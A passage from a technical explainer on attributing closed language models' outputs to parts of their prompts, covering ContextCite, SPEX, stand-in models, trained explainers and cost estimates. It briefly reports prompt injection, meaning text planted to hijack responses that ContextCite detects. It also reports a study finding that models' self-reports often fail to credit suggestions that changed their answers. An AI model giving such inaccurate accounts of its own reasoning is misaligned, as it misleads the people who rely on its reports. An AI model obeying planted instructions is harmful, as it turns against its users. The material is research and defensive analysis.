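The last row is leave-one-out. In the row above it, D gets a small negative score although it has no effect. A prompt without D can lack at most one other sentence, so approvals are more common when D is missing, and a linear fit can't fully correct for this. A developer planning a small edit should probably remove few parts at a time. Someone who wants to know which evidence the response depends on needs to remove more, because duplicates such as A and B show their effect only when both are gone.

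### gSMILE: applying the recipe to generated text

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that needs only the text of the responses. gSMILE removes or replaces words in the prompt and compares each new response with the original by Word Mover's Distance. This measure represents the words of both texts as embeddings and finds the smallest total movement needed to turn one set into the other. Keeping important words reduces the distance, so their weights are negative and the user has to reverse the sign.

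The same measure, applied to the prompts, sets the weights. If δ is the distance between an altered prompt and the original, that prompt's weight is

π = exp(−(δ/σ)²)

where σ is a setting. A prompt at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of only 0.02.

The researchers asked three models "What is the meaning of life?" and reported the weighted R² for different numbers of altered prompts:

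| Altered prompts | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Dehghani and colleagues suggest that extra altered prompts may dilute the overall pattern, and they recommend 64 to 128 as a compromise. A simpler explanation is that the results for 32 prompts are unreliable. The model has one weight for each of six words, and fitting six weights to 32 random numbers produces an R² of about 0.19 on average. This explains only part of the fall in R² as prompts are added, because the paper's adjusted R², which corrects for the number of weights, also drops from 0.64 to 0.41 for GPT-3.5. Chance may account for the rest, since the comparison used a single question. Judging by the figures for 256 prompts, which are the better guide, a linear model misses more than half of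 the variation.

The paper describes a significance test that excludes altered prompts whose responses did not clearly change, so that the regression uses only meaningful shifts. This step could seriously distort the scores, because an unchanged response is evidence that the missing words did not matter. In the refund example, the test would leave only the ten prompts with an approval rate of 10%, so every sentence would score 0.

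The paper's measure of faithfulness is also weak evidence. For each of three models, the paper measures how well the scores agree with hand-labelled keywords, then correlates that agreement with the models' published accuracy. A correlation across three points, even one of 0.99, doesn't show that removing the high-scoring words would change the responses.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, showed that the approach can work with fewer altered prompts than there are parts. Their method scores the sentences in the context, meaning the documents supplied with a question:

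1. Keep each sentence with a probability of one half, independently of the others.
2. Delete the remaining sentences, and compute the probability p that the model gives the original response, or a chosen statement in it.
3. Convert p to a logit, log[p/(1 − p)].
4. Repeat for 32 or more altered contexts.
5. Fit a linear model with LASSO, giving every altered context equal weight, and use its weights as the scores.

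A logit can take any value from minus to plus infinity, with 0 corresponding to a probability of 0.5, so predicting logits prevents impossible probabilities such as the −10% in the refund example. If the refund model predicts logits, its prediction for the empty prompt becomes 3.6%. It still predicts 50% for C alone, because using logits does not account for interactions.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence context, and ContextCite uses 32 altered versions of that context. Ordinary least squares would fail here because infinitely many combinations of 98 weights fit 32 results perfectly. LASSO can succeed if only a few sentences matter.

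If a single sentence determines the response, the response's probability is higher in the contexts that include that sentence than in those that omit it. Another sentence could be mistaken for it only if the two were present in nearly the same contexts. The chance that at least one of the other 97 sentences matches it in 28 or more of the 32 contexts is about one in a thousand.

The number of altered contexts needed grows roughly in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. Doubling the context from 98 to 196 sentences requires about 15% more altered contexts, while doubling the number of sentences that matter requires twice as many.

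Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone at least doubled or halved the probability of a statement, and they usually found only a few relevant sentences. But this test misses sentences that repeat the same information, so the true number may be higher.

The ContextCite paper compares its method with leave-one-out, attention, gradients and the similarity of each sentence to the response. The tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets and measured how far the log probability of the response fell when the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences were removed. With 32 altered contexts, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods on this measure, and more contexts could improve it further. Its scores also did well on the linear datamodeling score, which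 measures how well they predict the effects of random deletions. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and a smaller one with Llama-3-70B gave similar results. In a separate comparison, equal weights found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP's weights, especially with few altered contexts.

ContextCite also detected text planted in a document to hijack the response. It ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. For Phi-3-mini, the rate was 85% to 90% in two sets of about 20 attacks. In some of the misses, the attack had only partly changed the response.

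The method predicted the effects of deletions less accurately when it scored single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because a statement depends on many words, or because words interact more strongly than sentences do. They also expect problems when several sentences contain the same information. They recommend testing the fitted model on a few altered contexts that were not used to fit it.

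### What a text-only version loses

ContextCite requires the model to score a fixed response, which the closed APIs covered earlier do not allow for ordinary generated text. A user with text-only access can keep the random deletions and the LASSO fit, but has to generate a new response for each altered context and compare it with the original. The fit then predicts similarity to the original response instead of the probability of that response.

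The first drawback is that the scores are less precise, because generated responses vary by chance. Suppose we measure whether each response contains a particular answer, and about half do. With one response for each of 32 altered contexts, each score has a standard error of about 0.18, even when only a few parts need scores. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes about 400 responses. With 98 sentences, a few weights will also look large by chance, so LASSO needs a stronger penalty, which may discard real effects.

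At a temperature near zero, small effects may disappear. It is also harder to explain one statement in a long response, because a newly generated response may omit the statement or word it differently. ContextCite can score every statement from the same altered contexts because each calculation covers all the tokens of the original response.

An advantage of generating new responses is that they can reveal when a statement depends on a source indirectly, through an earlier statement. Suppose a response says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If ContextCite explains only the second sentence, it keeps the first one fixed. The model can then work out the age from the first sentence even without the source of the birth year, so that source may score close to zero. If the model writes a new response without the source, both statements may disappear.

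### Interactions

A linear model fits the refund prompt badly because of interactions. A standard way to describe them is the Fourier expansion, which splits the value function into one term for every possible set of parts. If S is the set of parts kept in the prompt, then

v(S) = Σ_T F(T) × (−1)^|S∩T|

The sum covers every set T, and |S∩T| is the number of parts of T that are in the prompt. Each term is added when that number is even and subtracted when it is odd. The coefficient F(T) comes from averaging over all 2ⁿ subsets:

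F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S v(S) × (−1)^|S∩T|

For the refund prompt, the coefficients are:

| Set T | F(T) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| No parts | 0.4 (the average approval rate) | – |
| A; B; C | −0.1; −0.1; −0.3 | 73% |
| A and B; A and C; B and C | −0.1; 0.1; 0.1 | 20% |
| A, B and C | 0.1 | 7% |
| Any set containing D | 0 | 0% |

The variance of v is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the one for no parts, so each kind of term contributes a separate share. A linear model has only the single-part terms, which explain 73% of the variance. Adding pairs would raise this to 93%.

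Multiplying a pair's coefficient by four makes it easier to interpret. The result is the joint effect of the two parts minus the sum of their separate effects, averaged over the other parts. It is 0.4 for A and C, because the rule and the purchase date work together, and −0.4 for A and B, because each makes the other unnecessary, a difference that linear scores do not show.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

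A prompt with 100 parts has about 79 million possible interactions of up to five parts, far too many to test one by one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by assuming that only a few coefficients are large.

SPEX uses a designed set of altered prompts instead of a random one. Each batch has 256 prompts, one for each combination of eight on-off settings that determine which parts are present. This is too few to separate many of the coefficients, so SPEX can measure only sums of groups of them. But if few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.

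To find out which set a coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the batch but switches certain parts, removing those it had kept and restoring those it had removed. This reverses the coefficient's sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched parts, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the set. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so SPEX can usually identify the set even if a few signs are wrong.

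Kang and colleagues give the film comment "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX attributes their effect to the pair. In tests on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the effects of random masking up to 20% better than methods without interactions when the inputs were long. In one context of 128 sentences, its top three-sentence interaction was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

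*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 altered prompts for 100 parts. The method it introduces needs fewer because it uses the tendency of interactions to form a hierarchy. If three parts have a large joint coefficient, the pairs within them usually do too. To measure this, the researchers took the sets of parts with the largest coefficients and removed one part at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. This evidence comes from a small sentiment classifier and an image-text model, tested on 20 samples of film reviews and captioned images, so it is less certain that chat models behave the same way.

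ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Mask random subsets of parts and record the value for each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are decision trees built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, and keep only the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tests.
4. If it improves the predictions, re-estimate those coefficients from the recorded values.

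A decision tree represents interactions naturally. For the refund prompt, a single tree can first ask whether C is present, then A, then B, and this reproduces every approval rate exactly. Step 3 starts from the ends of the tree and works back. If a question asks about part i, and the branches without and with that part have coefficients L(T) and R(T), the combined coefficients are

F(T) = [L(T) + R(T)] / 2 and F(T with i) = [L(T) − R(T)] / 2

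At the question about B, the branches have values of 0.1 and 0.9, so the constant is 0.5 and the coefficient of B is −0.4. Applying the rule again at A and then at C gives the coefficients in the table above. This step uses only the fitted trees, so it needs no queries to the language model.

Ordinary scores can also be computed from the coefficients. A part's Banzhaf value is −2 times its own coefficient. Its Shapley value is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over all odd-sized sets T that contain the part. For A, the Shapley value is −2 × (−0.1 + 0.1/3) = 0.133, as before.

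Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX predicted the effects of masking about 15% to 25% better than LASSO on average. In the review and image tests, it matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many altered inputs. Removing the parts ProxySPEX identified as influential also changed the output over 20% more than removing those identified by LASSO. They add that Shapley scores can have a negative R² in tests like these, which means the scores can predict the results of heavy masking worse than a constant would.

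Even a tenth of the altered inputs that SPEX requires is a lot. The experiments used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n altered inputs, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word review. The trees also did poorly on artificial data in which groups of five parts interacted but no smaller groups did. Both papers acknowledge that a list of 200 interactions is much harder to read than one score per part.

### Use on closed models

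Almost all the evidence for these interaction methods comes from small open models. The question-answering tests used Llama models with at most about 8 billion parameters (*ProxySPEX* names different ones in its main text and appendix) and measured the perplexity of the original response, which is based on its log probability. The review tests used the classifier's raw score for "positive". Unlike generated text, these measures did not vary by chance.

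The SPEX paper includes one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Kang and colleagues gave it an altered version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track, and asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards that answer. The researchers suggest it may have been repeating the answer to the familiar puzzle. This is plausible, but they did not report rewording those four words to see whether the answer changed.

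That test worked because the answer was a single word and the researchers could measure the score the model gave to "true". It doesn't show that the method would work on a paragraph from a model that returns only text. *SMA* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a linear version for closed systems that retrieve documents. It fits a linear model to many altered inputs by ridge regression, which shrinks the weights without setting any to zero, and uses the scores to assess whether an output came from retrieved documents or from training.

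For closed models, Lauziere and colleagues suggest marking each response as right or wrong, or having another model rate it, and then fitting a regression with selected interactions. This is practical if the user suspects only a few parts of the prompt. Five parts have 32 combinations, and 40 responses to each make 1,280. With yes-or-no scoring, each Fourier coefficient then has a standard error of at most 0.014, so interactions as large as those in the refund prompt would be easy to detect.

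## Avoiding repeated calls: stand-in models, trained explainers and the model's own account

Even the five-part regression described above takes 1,280 responses from the closed model. A user can avoid most of these calls by scoring the prompt with an open model, training a separate network to predict the scores, or asking the closed model which parts mattered. All three methods produce numbers that look like attribution scores, but these may describe the open model, or show only which sentences share a topic, and be a poor guide to what the closed model did.

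### Scoring the response with a stand-in model

A stand-in model is an open model whose probabilities the user reads in place of the closed model's. The closed model writes the response once. The stand-in then reads the same prompt and computes how probable that exact response is, first with every part present and then with parts removed. If q is the stand-in's probability and R is the closed model's response, leave-one-out gives

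score(i) = log q(R | full prompt) − log q(R | prompt without part i)

This makes fixed-response scoring possible again. ContextCite and the Shapley methods also work with q. But the formula contains no probability from the closed model, and only the text of R connects the score to that model.

Suppose a prompt includes the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and the response is "Canberra". A large closed model has already learned this fact in training, so removing the sentence might lower the probability of the response only from 0.99 to 0.98, a score of 0.01. In a small stand-in that has learned the fact less well, the probability might fall from 0.9 to 0.3, a score of 1.10. That score is correct for the stand-in but greatly overstates the sentence's effect on the closed model.

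*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) measured how well small models can stand in for a large one. It calculated leave-one-out scores for Llama 3.1 70B's responses to HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, and then scored the same responses with smaller Llama models. Sentence scores from the 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's, and those from the 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88.

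These correlations are high, but every model in the comparison belongs to the Llama family. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel describe models in a family as sharing an architecture, a training objective and training data. They repeated some of the experiments with small Qwen models standing in for a large one. There is no small open Claude model to stand in for the closed ones. OpenAI and Google publish open models, gpt-oss and Gemma, but *AttriBoT* does not test them as stand-ins for the companies' closed models. They are reasonable candidates, though models from the same company are not necessarily trained in similar ways.

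### Stand-ins from other families

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence across model families. It compares five open models with six accessed through APIs: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models. The models answered questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers removed one sentence or word at a time and recorded the change in the difference between the log probabilities of "true" and "false", which APIs can usually supply for one-token answers.

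The table shows the median squared correlation between an open stand-in model's scores and an API model's scores. A value of 0.4 means a linear function of the stand-in's scores explains 40% of the variation in the API model's scores.

| Stand-in and API model | Pairs | Sentences | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 3 | 0.450 | 0.280 |
| Different families | 27 | 0.393 | 0.128 |
| All | 30 | 0.404 | 0.130 |

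A stand-in from another family therefore captures some of what influences a closed model's answer when whole sentences are scored, but little when single words are scored. The low figure for words is consistent with the weak cross-model correlations that Rauba and colleagues found with DBSA. Repeated runs of the same API model agreed closely, so chance variation in the outputs is not the explanation.

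Using a stand-in from the same family helps less than one might expect. The same-family figure of 0.450 comes from Llama-3.1-8B standing in for larger Llamas, but *AttriBoT* reports a correlation of 0.94 (0.88 when squared) for one of the same pairs. The task and the measure evidently matter at least as much as the family. One likely reason is that a HotpotQA answer is usually a name or phrase that appears in the text, so a few sentences have very large scores and dominate the correlation, whereas the answer to a yes-or-no question can depend on the whole passage.

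Chlenski and colleagues also looked for signs that a stand-in is trustworthy on a particular prompt. One useful sign was what they call support, the largest amount by which removing any one passage sentence weakens the stand-in's own answer. They ranked the prompts by Qwen 2.5 14B's support. In the top third, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's on 82% of prompts, compared with 47% in the rest. For the top third, a random choice would match GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time.

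The results were similar for the other five API models and when Llama-3.1-8B was the stand-in. API models agreed with each other about as often, on 78% of the prompts in Qwen's top third and 49% of the rest. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict a match.

High support was a good guide when Qwen answered "true", because one sentence usually states such an answer. It was a much weaker guide for "false", which often depends on something the passage leaves out. A more serious problem arose when the API model answered wrongly. If Qwen made the same mistake, their top sentences matched on 66% to 80% of the high-support prompts, but if Qwen answered correctly, they matched on only 40% to 49%. A stand-in that answers correctly may therefore be a poor guide to why the closed model was wrong, which is often what people want an attribution to explain.

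Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. They fitted LIME and KernelSHAP to Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and used the fitted models to predict GPT-4o's outputs on altered inputs. These predictions were over 90% as accurate as those from models fitted to GPT-4o itself. Predicting outputs is an easier test than matching the size of each effect. For example, if GPT-4o keeps its original answer on 75% of the altered inputs, always predicting that answer would be right 75% of the time, which is already 90% as accurate as a model fitted to GPT-4o that is right 83% of the time.

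Their practical tests are more informative because they edit GPT-4o's actual prompts. In one, they removed the lowest-scoring worked examples from a prompt for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. On average across eight tasks, they could remove 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own scores, 55% using the stand-in's and 46% at random. The stand-in's scores gave about two thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own scores gave. In another test, they added harmful examples to the prompt and then deleted the ones with negative scores. On film reviews, GPT-4o's accuracy recovered to 94.0% with the stand-in's scores and 94.2% with its own, compared with 87.1% after random deletion.

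*Sightline* (2026) also supports using stand-ins for large parts. In its method for applications that insert inputs into a prompt template, an open model reads the recorded calls and identifies which inputs flow into the output. The experiment treated each of four models in turn as closed and had the other three read its calls. The results ranged from 4.2 points worse to 3.2 points better than when the model read its own calls, and averaged 0.4 points worse. The comparison required access to the internals of all four models, so it only simulated the closed case.

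These studies suggest that a stand-in from another family can often find an influential document, worked example or sentence, but its scores for single words deserve little trust. If the closed model returns log probabilities for short answers, the user can first compare candidate stand-ins with it on a set of questions. Chlenski and colleagues found that the pairs of models whose answers agreed most closely also tended to have the most similar attribution scores.

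### RoPE-LIME

Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, apply the stand-in idea to gSMILE, the text-only method that fits a linear model to distances between responses. GPT-4o mini generates one response, and all the remaining work runs on a local Qwen model with 8 billion parameters:

1. Mask random sets of parts in the prompt.
2. For each masked prompt, have Qwen compute the probabilities of the tokens in GPT-4o mini's response.
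3. Measure how far they differ from the probabilities under the full prompt.
4. Fit a linear model to these differences, giving more weight to masked prompts that resemble the original.
5. Take the absolute value of each weight and divide it by their total.

The name comes from step 4, which measures similarity using embeddings that encode each token's position with a method called RoPE. Step 5 discards the sign, so a sentence that made the response less likely can get the same score as one that made it more likely.

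To compare RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, Picov and Goru labelled the five most influential words in each of 50 general-knowledge questions. They measured agreement with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen labelled word scores higher than a randomly chosen unlabelled one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With 60 altered prompts per question for each method, RoPE-LIME averaged 0.563 and gSMILE 0.431.

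The gap between the two scores is weak evidence that RoPE-LIME is better. RoPE-LIME is only slightly better than chance, and gSMILE is worse than chance by more than sampling error would easily explain. A result reliably below chance usually indicates a systematic error. gSMILE gives important words negative weights, which the user has to reverse, and the comparison may have omitted that step. If so, correcting it would raise gSMILE's score to 0.569, marginally above RoPE-LIME's. The paper does not say how it handled the sign.

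Picov and Goru also tested RoPE-LIME on HotpotQA, with sentences as the parts. They compared the scores with the supporting sentences that people had marked, and compared random masking with removing one sentence at a time:

| Sentences to score | Questions | AUROC, random masking | AUROC, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.891 | 0.772 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.653 | 0.466 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.641 | 0.447 |
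| 9–11 | 99 | 0.622 | 0.498 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.815 | 0.566 |

The figures for random masking are too optimistic because the researchers tried up to 18 combinations of settings for each row and reported the best score on the same questions they used to choose the settings. The bias is probably small in the first four rows, where the three best combinations scored nearly the same. In the last row, the best combination scored 0.815 and the next two scored 0.683 and 0.634, which suggests that luck raised the top score considerably.

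Both experiments compare the scores with human labels, so they measure plausibility. A sentence that a reader needs to answer a question may not have influenced GPT-4o mini, which could have learned the answer in training. Neither experiment tests whether RoPE-LIME explains GPT-4o mini, which would require removing high-scoring parts from that model's prompt.

### Explainers trained in advance

A trained explainer is a network that learns from many examples and then scores a new prompt without calling the closed model again. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes ESCI, a trained explainer for text-only access. Given a prompt, a response and a chosen sentence of that response, ESCI scores every sentence in the prompt.

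Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers collect the closed model's responses to many prompts, split prompts and responses into sentences, and turn each sentence into an embedding. They then train a network to give each prompt and response a number called the energy, which should be low when the two belong together. The training is contrastive, meaning that the network learns to tell true pairs from wrong ones. For a prompt x and its true response y, the loss is

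loss = −log [h(x, y) / (h(x, y) + Σ h(x′, y′))], where h(x, y) = exp(−E(x, y)/τ)

E is the energy, τ is a setting, and the sum covers the wrong pairs. Suppose τ is 1 and there is one wrong pair. If both pairs have an energy of 2, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the true pair's energy falls to 1 and the wrong pair's rises to 3, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

In the second stage, the energy network trains another network, the interpreter. The interpreter gives each prompt sentence a weight between 0 and 1, which divides the prompt into a selected portion and a remainder. Its loss is

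loss = E(selected portion, chosen sentence) − E(remainder, chosen sentence) + λ × (sum of the weights)

The interpreter therefore learns to select only the sentences that fit the chosen response sentence. The last term discourages it from selecting everything. After training, the interpreter runs without calling the closed model. Training takes about 20,000 calls, which the researchers estimate is as many as LIME would need to explain 20 prompts.

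What ESCI learns about a particular model depends on the wrong pairs used in training. Some combine a prompt with a response written by a person or a different language model. These teach the network what distinguishes the closed model, but much of that is style. When Rezaee and colleagues used only wrong pairs of this kind, the network reacted strongly to stock openings such as "Okay!". Other wrong pairs combine part of one prompt with part of the response to another. They get 90% of the weight in the final version and teach the network which prompt sentences go with which response sentences. But two randomly chosen prompts are usually about different subjects, so the network could often identify the wrong pair by topic alone.

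Rezaee and colleagues tested whether the energy network had learned more than broad topic, using 500 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each contained a response sentence, a prompt sentence that led to it logically, and a distractor on the same topic that did not. The network ranked the supporting sentence above the distractor 95.4% of the time, so it had learned more than topic. However, the correct answers came from Gemini, and the researchers did not remove either sentence from the closed model's prompt. The test shows that the network can identify text that supports a statement, which is closer to corroborative attribution.

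If a shop's model approves every refund regardless of the policy, removing the policy would change nothing. ESCI could still easily give the policy a high score, because a policy sentence about refunds within 30 days fits well with the response sentence "Your refund is approved". In an optional training step that would help with such cases, the closed model responds to shortened prompts and the energy network learns from the results. Without this step, ESCI gets no data on what happens when a sentence is missing, although its selections did beat random ones in removal tests.

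One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to judge such scores by eye. A user asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and adds "Explain like I'm five", and the response mentions a box of cookies. For one sentence of this response, ESCI gave the instruction 0.82 and the question 0.18. An OpenAI model rating the same sentences gave the instruction 0 and the question 0.70. ESCI may well be right, since the instruction probably explains the cookies, but confirming this would require deleting the instruction.

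An explainer can also learn directly from removals. AT2, a method from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, removes random parts of many prompts and records how the response's probability changes. It then learns how much to rely on each of the model's attention heads, the components that produce its attention values:

score(i) = Σ θ(h) × (attention that head h gives to part i)

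The sum covers all the heads, and θ(h) is the learned weight of head h. The scores were about as good as those from methods that make many removals for every new response. Because AT2 needs attention values, customers of a closed API can use it only on a stand-in model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead trains language models to predict the effects of removing parts of an input. Such an explainer could learn from a closed model's actual responses to altered prompts, and its scores would then be better evidence about that model than scores based on which texts belong together.

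### Asking the model itself

The cheapest method is to ask the closed model to score the sentences of the prompt itself. The user numbers the sentences, sends them back with the response, and asks how much the response would have changed without each one, on a scale from 0 to 100. This wording is better than asking which sentences were "important", because a model could reasonably call a sentence important if it supports an answer the model would have given anyway. Repeating the request with the sentences in another order shows how stable the scores are.

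Alternatively, the original prompt can include an instruction to end the response with a line naming what the model relied on. This takes no extra call, but the instruction may itself affect the response.

When a model is asked in a separate request to explain an earlier response, it normally has no record of the probabilities or intermediate values behind that response. It generates a likely explanation from the prompt and response, much as any other model would. The explanation may be accurate, but this has to be checked by changing the prompt and seeing how the output changes.

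Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ran such a check on eleven leading models. The models answered factual questions after a user had suggested an answer, and ended with a line naming any outside information they had relied on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had first given the suggested answer but repeated it in at most one of the four new responses. They counted it as not influential if the model had first given a different answer, or if it gave the suggested one in at least three of the new responses. They excluded cases where the model first gave the suggested answer and repeated it in exactly two.

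They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model acknowledged an influential suggestion and how often it correctly did not credit one that had no influence. Guessing gives 0.50, as does always or never crediting the suggestion. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them acknowledged influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 distinguished the two cases better, acknowledging 55% of influential suggestions and crediting 23% of those that had made no difference.

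With only four repetitions, some of the labels must be wrong. But wrong labels cannot explain the low scores, because models that the researchers trained for the task did far better under the same labelling rule. Their training method, CREDIT, rewrites only the final line of a model's own responses, so that it names the information if removing it would have changed the answer and reads "none" otherwise. Training on these corrected responses raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. It also helped when the answer agreed with the suggestion, where simply comparing the two cannot show whether the suggestion changed the answer.

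Less direct approaches failed. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning reached 0.74 in that reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in its final answer. Telling the untrained model to name only information that had changed its answer gave 0.51, so careful wording doesn't guarantee an accurate report. CREDIT generalized only partly to other kinds of information, and training on user suggestions alone made reports about other sources worse. Because CREDIT changes the model's weights, customers of a closed model mostly depend on the provider to do something similar.

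The wording of the question may also influence a model's report. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asks models that read both text and images what they would answer without one of the inputs, such as a film poster, and compares these predictions with their actual answers. The standard question told the models to expect the same answer if the missing input would add nothing. This might encourage predictions of no change, so the researchers repeated the test on two models with four other wordings.

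The ESCI paper provides a more favourable test and also compares a model's own account with other models' accounts. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B wrote short biographies from lists of facts, and several models scored how much each fact had influenced a chosen sentence. Rezaee and colleagues then generated new biographies, some from only the selected facts and others from only the remaining ones. An entailment model scored how well the chosen sentence followed from each new biography. The table shows the average score for the selected facts minus that for the remaining facts, so higher is better.

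| Scores from | Llama's biographies | Gemma's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.066 | 0.143 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.083 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.050 | 0.168 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

Both models' accounts of themselves were much better than random selection. Gemma explained its own biographies better than the other models did, but Gemini and Gemma explained Llama's better than Llama did. When the researchers measured embedding similarity instead of entailment, both models' accounts had negative results. A model's report seems to contain useful information about which facts matter, but models did not consistently explain themselves better than outside models did. In the TokenSHAP experiment described earlier, Llama 3's ratings of single words were barely better than random scores.

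### Citations

Some providers' APIs can return citations that link statements in a response to passages in the supplied documents or on the web. These citations normally identify passages that support a statement, which may not be the passages that led the model to write it. They might therefore omit a planted instruction that hijacked the response. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel also distinguish such citations from scores based on removing parts of the input.

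Citations can instead be based on measured effects. *SelfCite* (2025) describes a simple rule for choosing which sentences to cite from their ContextCite scores. These citations reflect influence on the model whose probabilities produced the scores. For a closed model, that would again be a stand-in.

### Shortlist first, then test on the closed model

These methods are most useful for deciding which parts of a prompt to test directly. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used a small model to discard most of the sentences, then scored the rest with a large one. On HotpotQA, the ten sentences that Llama 8B scored highest included 85% of those with unusually large effects on Llama 70B. A stand-in from another family would probably miss more, so a longer shortlist is sensible for closed models.

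For a closed model, the procedure could be:

1. Score every part with a stand-in, and ask the closed model for its own account.
2. Shortlist the parts that score highly in either list. Add any that contain a relevant name, number or negation, or that look like planted instructions.
3. Remove each shortlisted part from the full prompt, send the result to the closed model several times, and measure the change.
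4. Remove the whole shortlist at once.
5. Send only the shortlist, together with the question.

With 40 sentences and a shortlist of eight, this takes 11 versions of the prompt, including the original, compared with 41 for leave-one-out on every sentence.

Step 3 differs from *AttriBoT*, which re-scores the shortlisted sentences in a shortened prompt that contains nothing else from the documents. That saves computation but can change the scores. Suppose the shortlist for the refund request contains the purchase date and the refund rule but not the receipt. Removing the purchase date lowers the approval rate by 80 percentage points in the shortened prompt but has no effect in the full prompt, because the receipt is still there.

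Steps 4 and 5 check for parts that the shortlist missed. If removing the whole shortlist doesn't change the response, the remaining text or the model's training is enough to produce it. If keeping only the shortlist changes the response, something outside the shortlist contributed. For example, a shortlist with the purchase date and the receipt but not the refund rule would fail step 5, because the model would no longer approve the refund.

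Someone who needs attributions for many similar prompts can test the stand-in once and then rely on it more heavily. Liu, Yu and colleagues do this by explaining a sample of prompts both ways. For each prompt, they calculate

d = (accuracy of the stand-in's explanation) − 0.9 × (accuracy of the direct explanation)

where accuracy means how well the explanation predicts the expensive model's outputs on altered prompts. If these accuracies are 0.80 and 0.85, d is 0.035. The researchers add prompts one at a time, up to 50, and accept the stand-in once a 99% confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above zero. Checking the interval after every prompt makes a wrong acceptance more likely than the 99% suggests. In their experiments, though, nearly 99% of the stand-ins that passed did meet the standard.

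Even after a stand-in passes this test, the procedure compares the two models' answers on each new prompt and explains the expensive model directly if they differ. *Surrogate Fidelity* supports this rule, since it found the stand-in least reliable when the closed model made a mistake that the stand-in did not share. Two models can still give the same answer for different reasons, so any score used for an important decision needs its own test on the closed model.

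## Counting the calls and the cost

Scoring one prompt on a closed model can cost a few cents or several hundred dollars. The user can estimate the bill in advance with a simple formula:

cost = V × m × (I × a + O × b + c)

V is the number of versions of the prompt, including the original, and m is the number of responses to each, so V × m is the number of calls. I and O are the numbers of input and output tokens per call, a and b are their prices, and c is the cost of measuring one response.

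The last term is usually small. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists an embedding model at $0.02 per million tokens, and BERTScore can run on the user's own computer. The cost is higher if another large model judges the responses, because every response then needs a second paid call.

The output term, O, is easy to underestimate because providers charge for hidden reasoning as output. Google, for example, describes its output price as "including thinking tokens". If a model generates 1,000 hidden tokens before a 100-token response, O is 1,100. The number of hidden tokens varies with the question and the reasoning setting, so it is worth sending the original prompt ten times and averaging the token counts the API reports.

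With leave-one-out, doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the input cost, because it doubles both the number of versions and the tokens in each. Very long prompts may also carry a surcharge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output.
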